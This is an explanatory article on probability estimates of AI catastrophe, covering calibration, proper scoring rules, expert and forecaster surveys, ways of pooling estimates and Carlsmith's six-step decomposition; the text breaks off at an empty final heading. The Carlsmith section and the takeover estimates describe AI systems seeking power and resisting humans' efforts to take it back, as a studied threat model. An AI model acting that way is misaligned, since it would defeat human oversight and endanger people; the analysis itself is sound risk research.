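# Calibrated confidence in forecasts of advanced AI risk, and its limits

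## What a probability of AI catastrophe means and how forecasts are scored

Many people who build, study or forecast artificial intelligence (AI) state a probability that it will cause a catastrophe. This figure is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It usually means a person's degree of belief that AI will bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Published figures range from near 0% to near 100%. One made headlines in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade".

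The reaction included considerable irritation with p(doom) itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggested that people make up a figure because keeping all the strands of the question in mind is vexing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Nobody has measured p(doom) the way one measures a temperature, but whether the number means anything depends on what kind of probability it is.

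### Frequency and degree of belief

In one everyday sense, a probability is a frequency. An insurer who gives a driver a 4% chance of crashing this year has counted drivers and crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a problem with this view. A coin tossed exactly once lands heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias, so a pure frequency view cannot give it a 50% chance of heads. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one particular person.

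The arrival of AI systems more capable than people is a single case in a strong sense. It happens once or not at all, and there are no records of a few hundred earlier planets that tried it. One can borrow a frequency from somewhere else, say from past technologies that people feared, or from species that met a cleverer competitor. But those two classes suggest very different rates, and counting cannot settle which of them AI belongs to. (This is the reference class problem, and it also troubles the insurer, whose driver is at once a man, a non-smoker and an owner of a red car.)

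The other sense of probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied it to betting. Someone has a credence of 0.1 in an event if they would as readily buy as sell, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Taken literally, this definition works badly for the end of the world, because a winner could not collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a man who placed a bet during the 1999 solar eclipse that would have paid him a million pounds if the world had ended. The usual fix is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not they would place the bet. In this sense, a person can have a credence in a one-off event. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN, in a remark that Axios quotes, that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", which is still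 a credence, though it may be a poor one.

A person's credences have to be consistent with one another. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that an AI catastrophe will happen and 0.6 that it will not would pay 60p for each of two tickets, one paying £1 if it happens and the other paying £1 if it does not. They would spend £1.20 and collect exactly £1 either way. The rules of probability exclude sure losses of this kind, which philosophers call Dutch books, but they exclude very little else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person could obey all of them and still be nearly certain of something absurd. Two people with credences of 1% and 99% in the same catastrophe can both be consistent. Finding out which of them has better judgement requires comparing their credences with events, on a question whose outcome can be observed.

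### Outcome, deadline and condition

Answers to "What is your p(doom)?" can't be scored as the question is worded, because it doesn't define the outcome, set a deadline, or specify whether the answer should assume anything about what people do in the meantime.

Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "the last human drawing the last breath". Forecasting panels have often asked about an "AI catastrophe", which their questions define as an event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity, or 830 million of the 8.3 billion people alive. Any extinction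 caused by AI would also count as an AI catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. If AI systems permanently took control but left everyone alive, that would be an existential catastrophe that didn't meet the panels' death threshold.

Some forecasts use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts in a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative estimated a 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm within five years if developers and governments add no further safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. Hubinger's figure was also about 10%, but the match is a coincidence, because a million deaths is less than one eight-thousandth of humanity and the financial loss could occur without any deaths. The experts' question is still complete, since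 it specifies an outcome with thresholds, a deadline and a condition.

A forecast's deadline can easily change when people repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to 2036. Shendruk quoted him accurately but gave the deadline as 2030 a few lines later. The phrase became "this decade" in the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), although the article itself has it right. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4% a year, or about 22% by 2036. Few people think the risk is the same every year, but the shorter deadline makes the claim much stronger on any view.

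Conditions cause more trouble because people tend to leave them unstated. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several quantities that people call p(doom). Some are unconditional forecasts over different periods, such as 5 to 10 years or 80 to 200 years. Others are the chance of dying shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of what human minds can do) or of superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability). An estimate that assumes AGI will be built leaves out the chance that nobody builds it.

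In an invented example, two forecasters agree that the risk is 40% if AI development is not slowed and 5% if it is. One thinks a slowdown is 80% likely, the other 20%. The first forecaster's overall probability, or p(doom), is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%, and the second's is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. They disagree only about politics, not about AI, but a reader couldn't tell this from their p(doom) figures.

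Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, wants people to drop the unconditional number for a related reason. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he argues that the useful quantity is the probability of doom conditional on an action, and that people would learn more about each other's views by asking which minimum policy would prevent extinction. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that it was unclear whether such a policy had to reduce the chance of extinction to 10%, 1% or zero. That objection seems fair, because hardly any policy prevents a risk with certainty, so the policy question also needs a probability, though a better specified one.

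### Calibration

A well-specified question has an answer once its deadline passes, and a forecaster who has answered many such questions has a track record. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey explained what makes such a record good. He imagined a man who forms some degree of belief that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever he sees a yellow one. Ramsey wrote that the best degree of belief is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

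This match is now called calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about one in ten of the claims they gave 10% came true, and likewise for every other probability they use. Overconfidence means stating probabilities nearer to 0 or 1 than the record supports, as when claims given 95% come true 80% of the time, or claims given 2% come true 15% of the time. Underconfidence is the reverse, as when claims given 70% come true 90% of the time. A low probability can be as overconfident as a high one, because someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% is expressing great confidence, just as someone who puts it at 99.9% is.

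### Scores that reward honesty

To compare forecasters, we want a single score for each one's whole record, but a careless choice of score distorts the forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that weather forecasters under assessment often find it easier to play the scoring system than to analyse the weather, and so forecast something other than what they expect. He proposed a score that would remove this temptation. In its present form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. Brier's original version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures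 are twice today's.

To see why the score rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster's true credence in an event is p, and they are considering whether to state some other number q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is q². The score they should expect is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and multiplying out and regrouping turns this into

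(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q. The first is a square, so its minimum is zero, which it reaches only when q = p. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating their true credence, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. A forecaster whose credence is 10% expects a score of 0.09 if they report it. Reporting 50% to be on the safe side raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 0% to sound decisive raises it to 0.10.

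The squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome can reward forecasters for misstating their credence. A forecaster with credence p who announces q would then expect a penalty of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p). For any p below one half, this is smallest at q = 0, so a forecaster who thought an AI catastrophe 40% likely would do best by announcing that it was impossible.

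The logarithmic score is the other common proper rule. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln q if the event occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Its expected value is also lowest at q = p. The two rules differ in how they treat small probabilities, which much of the argument about AI concerns. If an event occurs, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for a forecaster who said 10%, 0.98 for one who said 1% and 1 for one who said 0%. The logarithmic penalties are 2.3, 4.6 and infinity. A forecaster who wrongly calls an event impossible therefore does only slightly worse under the Brier score than one who gave it 1%, but receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score that no later forecasts can offset.

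### Calibrated and uninformative

Neither score measures calibration alone. In Brier's paper it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and he worked out that a forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart should forecast 30% every time, which scores 0.21 on today's scale. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which occasions are more likely to be rainy.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy turned this observation into a formula in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives it as

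Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The reliability term compares each forecast value with how often events occurred when that value was given, and averages the squared gap over all forecasts. Despite the name, a larger reliability term means worse calibration, and a calibrated forecaster gets zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between those same frequencies and the overall rate of events. It is large when the frequency of events differs widely between forecast values, and it is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty is the overall rate times one minus that rate, so it depends only on the events.

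A second forecaster judges 100 cases, and the event occurs in 30 of them. She can partly tell the cases apart. She says 60% for fifty cases, 30 of which have the event, and 0% for the other fifty, none of which do. She is right about both rates, so her reliability term is also zero. Her resolution is ½ × (0.6 − 0.3)² + ½ × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and her score is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12. A third forecaster sorts the cases just as well but exaggerates, saying 90% where the second says 60%.

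| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% for half, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Says 90% for half, 0% for the rest | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.165 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second is informative. The third is badly overconfident but still scores better than the first, and his fault is easier to correct. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction after the fact can fix poor reliability but cannot improve resolution. Anyone who knows the third forecaster's habits can read his 90% as 60% and recover the score of 0.12. No similar correction can improve the first forecaster's predictions, because they are all 30%.

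Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every proper score, including the logarithmic score, decomposes in the same way as the Brier score.

### A single forecast

The reliability term in Murphy's formula, which measures calibration, compares stated probabilities with the frequencies of events, and estimating a frequency takes many cases. Suppose someone says in 2026 that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036. The forecast scores 0.01 if 2036 arrives without one and 0.81 if the catastrophe happens. A calibrated forecaster should sometimes get either result, so neither shows that 10% was wrong. One outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. Asking more people does not help much, since a thousand forecasts of the same event would all be scored against the same single outcome.

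Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof. Her objection is strong against a lone p(doom) figure but weaker against a forecaster who has also answered several hundred other questions, because those answers can turn out to be wrong. That record measures the forecaster's calibration, though, and a single estimate such as 10% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated on its own.

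## Asking people: surveys, panels, tournaments and personal estimates

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from asking people, including AI researchers, professional forecasters and those who work on AI safety. Their typical answers for this century range from under 1% to 25%. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, and the rest depends on whom the organisers asked, which outcome and deadline they specified, and how they combined the answers into one number.

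### A survey of AI researchers

The most frequently quoted survey is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by Katja Grace and colleagues. They wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. In their general question about extinction, they asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half of them therefore said 5% or less. The mean is about three times as high as the median because a minority gave very large probabilities.

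The general question has no deadline. Grace and colleagues gave other respondents, picked at random, slightly different versions.

| What AI researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

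The figure in the last row should not be higher than the one in the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, and a war fought with AI-designed weapons would be another, so the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random allocation should have produced groups with similar views. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

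In another question, researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to leave room for four other outcomes may have kept some people from giving very high numbers.

Wording can matter far more than this outside the profession. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament asked members of the public for the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 from any cause. The median answer in percentages was 5%. When the form instead asked for odds of "1 in" some number, and gave examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million.

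The second form changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Plausibly, people who type a percentage treat 1% as roughly the smallest possible answer, while people who have just read about lightning don't. Experts may be less swayed by such changes, but they too usually answer in percentages.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most elaborate attempt so far to get careful numerical forecasts from specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, chosen for their record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams made up only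 of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. FRI gave prizes for written rationales that helped other people forecast better.

It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2100, and impossible if no one survives to be paid. For questions beyond 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and earns more the closer they get. The hope is that the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude is to think hard about the question. But the method also rewards knowing how one's own group thinks. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that superforecasters scored better than experts because they predicted other superforecasters better. The two groups predicted experts about equally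 well.

In the tournament, the deaths in an AI catastrophe had to occur within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

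The 3% estimate of extinction from AI is the median answer of 29 AI experts in the tournament, though people often quote it as the estimate of the whole tournament. The median for the 88 superforecasters who answered the same question was about one-eighth of that.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They think this is harder to explain if participants were updating methodically on evidence than if they were looking to confirm their existing views because any embarrassing feedback was decades away. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. That pattern fits their explanation,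 though it would also appear if the worried participants were right that the danger is further in the future.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as AI that can cheaply substitute for all human labour or has an equally profound effect, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. When FRI kept the assumption but moved the deadline to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of little more than two. The superforecasters apparently expected an extinction caused by AI to take longer, so the 2100 deadline widened the gap. Only 23 experts answered these follow-up questions, so the ratios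 are rough.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later study of a smaller group, chosen because they disagreed. The 22 participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%.

Here an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either a tiny world economy or fewer than a million people. As a check, FRI also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity dies within a five-year period before 2100, whether or not the damage is permanent. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The concerned group's figure was therefore 32 times the sceptics' on this question, compared with about 170 times on the first, so some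 of the sceptics' confidence was that humanity could recover.

### Following one panel over time

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's launch paper, describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, including computer scientists and economists. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, as the tournament defined it. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports expert medians of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

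In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave a figure of 12% for 2100, and the fall to LEAP's 5% may reflect differences between the two panels. The tournament's figure comes from 30 AI experts who volunteered for months of debate about existential risk, whereas LEAP recruited a larger and broader group. The fall could also mean that experts were reassured by the new AI systems, which improved enormously over the following four years. Measuring how opinion has changed requires asking the same people the same question again, which LEAP is designed to do.

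In the ninth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts also estimated the risk under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 2% and 10%. Experts may therefore disagree about the overall risk mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

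LEAP's forecasts also vary greatly with the size of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, but a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by then. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, slightly higher than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament they had given the largest disasters much lower probabilities than AI experts did, so they don't give low probabilities to all serious harms.

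### Twenty-four risks rated separately

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk, in three rounds in late 2025 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). In this method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. For each type of risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity for the five years to late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included the thresholds NDTV reported (a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) as well as civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy.

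The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments add no further safeguards. Among the top-ranked risks, AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. These figures are averages across the panel.

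The experts gave no overall figure, so NDTV's single 10% chance was not theirs. In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the risks because the categories overlap. For example, a race between developers might lead one to release an AI with dangerous capabilities, and a single disaster would then count under both headings. If 18 risks of 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. If all the risks were different labels for the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as that of the largest risk. The panel's numbers therefore imply an overall chance above 20%, but don't show how far above.

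The Delphi panel's estimate is high compared with LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event does happen by 2050, they thought there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, for all AI risks together. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to one category of risk alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths rather than 50.

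The Delphi panel could also count political and social harms, and its assumption of no further safeguards raises its estimates. Its averages give more weight to very high answers than LEAP's medians do. Saeri and colleagues caution that their probabilities summarise expert beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. They also note that small changes to the severity levels could move individual risks across the 10% line.

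### Who gets invited, and who answers

The highest median from any of these groups comes from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%.

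The lowest answer at the summit equals the median among AI researchers on a very similar question. This is largely due to selection, since few people who think the risk is one in a million spend their careers on it, and those who do are unlikely to be invited. One critic of the survey objected that organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays promoting some of those ideas, and then reported their agreement as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that attendees had voted up many of those essays themselves, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

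Selection makes 59 answers from one community much weaker evidence than 59 answers from people who reached their views separately, but it doesn't show that the safety leaders are wrong. Some of them presumably joined the field because they had studied the arguments and found them convincing, and a survey that left them out would lose people who have thought about the question for years. Selection also works in the other direction, since, as Kestin and Soares point out, people who choose to build AI may be inclined to see less danger in it.

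Summit attendees also disagreed about what they were estimating, so their median of 25% combines estimates based on different definitions. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another would not count a future in which humanity deliberately handed power to AI successors that kept many of humanity's values.

Selection is harder to see in broader samples. Only 17% of the people Grace's team contacted for the previous edition of the researcher survey, in 2022, replied, and researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives AI risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect their social circles.

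Kestin and Soares provide an extreme case. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, and then discussed it with Kestin. Before the talk, the audience answered the same general question as the researchers, but with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% band, compared with the researchers' median of 5%. After about an hour of talk and discussion, it was in the 60–80% band.

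Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The audience also became more confident in its answers. Hearing a good argument for the first time is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, but the speaker and the setting strongly influenced which arguments people heard. The tournament's participants had already heard most of these arguments, which may be why four months of debate changed their estimates less.

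### Individuals' own numbers

Public figures who give personal estimates also choose which outcome to estimate. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as Axios reported it. FRI describes this as his estimate of human extinction within the next few decades, but things could go really badly without extinction. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is explicitly about extinction, so the gap between the two men's views may be smaller or larger than the gap between their figures.

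Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also says he mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction. A headline could defensibly attribute either 35% or 9% to Shlegeris, provided it named the outcome.

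Hinton usually puts the risk at 10% to 20%. He has said that his own view would put it above 50%, but that he gives the lower figure to allow for people he takes seriously who think the risk is smaller. His public number is already a kind of average, so treating it and those people's estimates as independent opinions counts those people twice.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at the top of the range, at above 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is near the bottom. He has declined to give an exact figure but has said that extinction from AI is less likely than from an asteroid. When the philosopher David Thorstad, another sceptic, had to name a number in 2021, he gave 0.00002% by 2070. At least a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters gave an even lower probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Sceptics who find the exercise misguided often give no number,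 so lists of famous people's p(doom) leave many of them out and look more alarming than they should.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that a probability carries no authority by itself, and that a policymaker who acts on one must be able to explain it to the public. One of its authors advises LEAP, so they don't oppose forecasting in general, but they hold that nobody has a validated model of existential risk from AI. Their demand for reasons is fair, and a bare 25% or 99% doesn't meet it. It has less force against someone like Shlegeris, who breaks the estimate into parts that others can dispute.

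### From one deadline to another

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has reportedly put the risk at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Converting figures with different deadlines into a risk per year makes them comparable, and the method works for any disaster that can happen only once. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of surviving each of n years in turn is (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of disaster within n years is 1 − (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>.

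A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, over three years. Christiano's three-year estimate is 15%, so his figures imply that the annual risk will rise. They give a 96% chance of getting through the first year and an 85% chance of getting through all three, so the chance of getting through the second and third years, given survival of the first, is 0.85 ÷ 0.96, or 88.5%. If the risk is the same in each of those two years, it is about 5.9% a year.

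The calculation is less reliable when extended beyond Christiano's deadline. If the risk stayed at 5.9% a year, his ten-year figure would be about 44%. But he might expect the danger to peak and then pass, because people either solve the problem or stop building such systems.

The same conversion works on panels that gave forecasts for several deadlines. The table shows the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe implied by each group's median forecasts, starting from the date of each survey.

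| Group | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

In 2022 both groups expected little danger before 2030 and the most danger in the following twenty years. The LEAP medians instead imply nearly the same risk every year until the end of the century. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a dangerous period when machines first overtake people, so a steady risk would be a strange view for one person to hold. It makes more sense as a blend of views from people who expect that period in different decades or not at all. Even so, the LEAP medians do not put most of the risk in the next ten years, and a reader who saw only the headline figure of 5% by 2100 could not tell that.

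### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five forecasters give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Their mean is 15.2%, their median is 5%, and the geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability, is 4.0%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five odds. The table shows how each summary changes when one forecaster changes their estimate.

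| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |

The mean is the right answer for someone who believes that one of the five forecasters is right but has no idea which. They would give each estimate a one-in-five chance of being correct, which makes their overall probability 15.2%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention might reason this way, because a 20% chance that the most worried forecaster is right deserves attention. The drawback is that the highest answer dominates the mean. The person who said 50% supplies 10 of the 15.2 percentage points, and the mean would hardly change if the lowest two forecasters both said zero.

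FRI reports medians, which a single eccentric or careless answer can't move far. That is useful in a survey of hundreds of strangers, some of whom may have misread the question. But the median doesn't reflect how high the estimates above it are, and the medians for separate risks don't necessarily add up to the median for the combined risk. For example, suppose one forecaster sees a 10% risk from misuse of AI and none from loss of control, a second sees the reverse, and a third sees no risk from either. The median is then zero for each risk and 10% for the two combined.

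The geometric mean of odds suits a different assumption, that every forecaster has made a noisy measurement of the same risk and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds also double, which is not generally true of the mean. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny numbers. If one forecaster moves from one in a thousand to one in a million, a change that makes little practical difference, the pooled estimate falls from 4.0% to 1.0%. A single answer of exactly zero would make the pooled estimate zero, and in the tournament seven people gave that answer for extinction from AI by 2100.

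With the seven zeros removed, the middle 90% of the tournament's answers to that question ranged from about one in a million to 37%. When answers differ this much, the formula for combining them can change the result as much as the choice of experts, so a mean or median is much more informative when reported with the full range.

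## Building an estimate from a chain of steps

A forecaster who gives a single number for the risk from AI doesn't have to show how they arrived at it. An alternative is to split the catastrophe into conditions that must all hold, estimate each one and multiply. Forecasters call this decomposition, and it relies on a basic rule of probability. For three conditions A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

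Each later estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose a traveller's first flight has a 50% chance of being late. She will miss her connection 40% of the time if it is late and 4% of the time if it isn't. The chance of a late flight and a missed connection is 50% × 40%, or 20%. If she instead multiplied 50% by her overall chance of missing the connection, 22%, she would wrongly get 11%.

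### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known decomposition of AI risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He focused on systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system with the wrong goals would have a reason to acquire it and to resist anyone trying to take it back.

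Each of his percentages assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

1. Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
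4. High-impact failure: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He was especially unsure about alignment difficulty. He expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power, but developers need only one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. Training against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

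Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he used low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Carlsmith's figures are now out of date. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the individual steps. His main doubt about incentives was that planning might not prove very useful. That doubt looks much weaker now that AI companies sell agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. But even if feasibility and incentives were both certain, his other four figures would give only 9.9%, so his revision probably also reflects greater worry about the later steps.

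### Other people's numbers for the same steps

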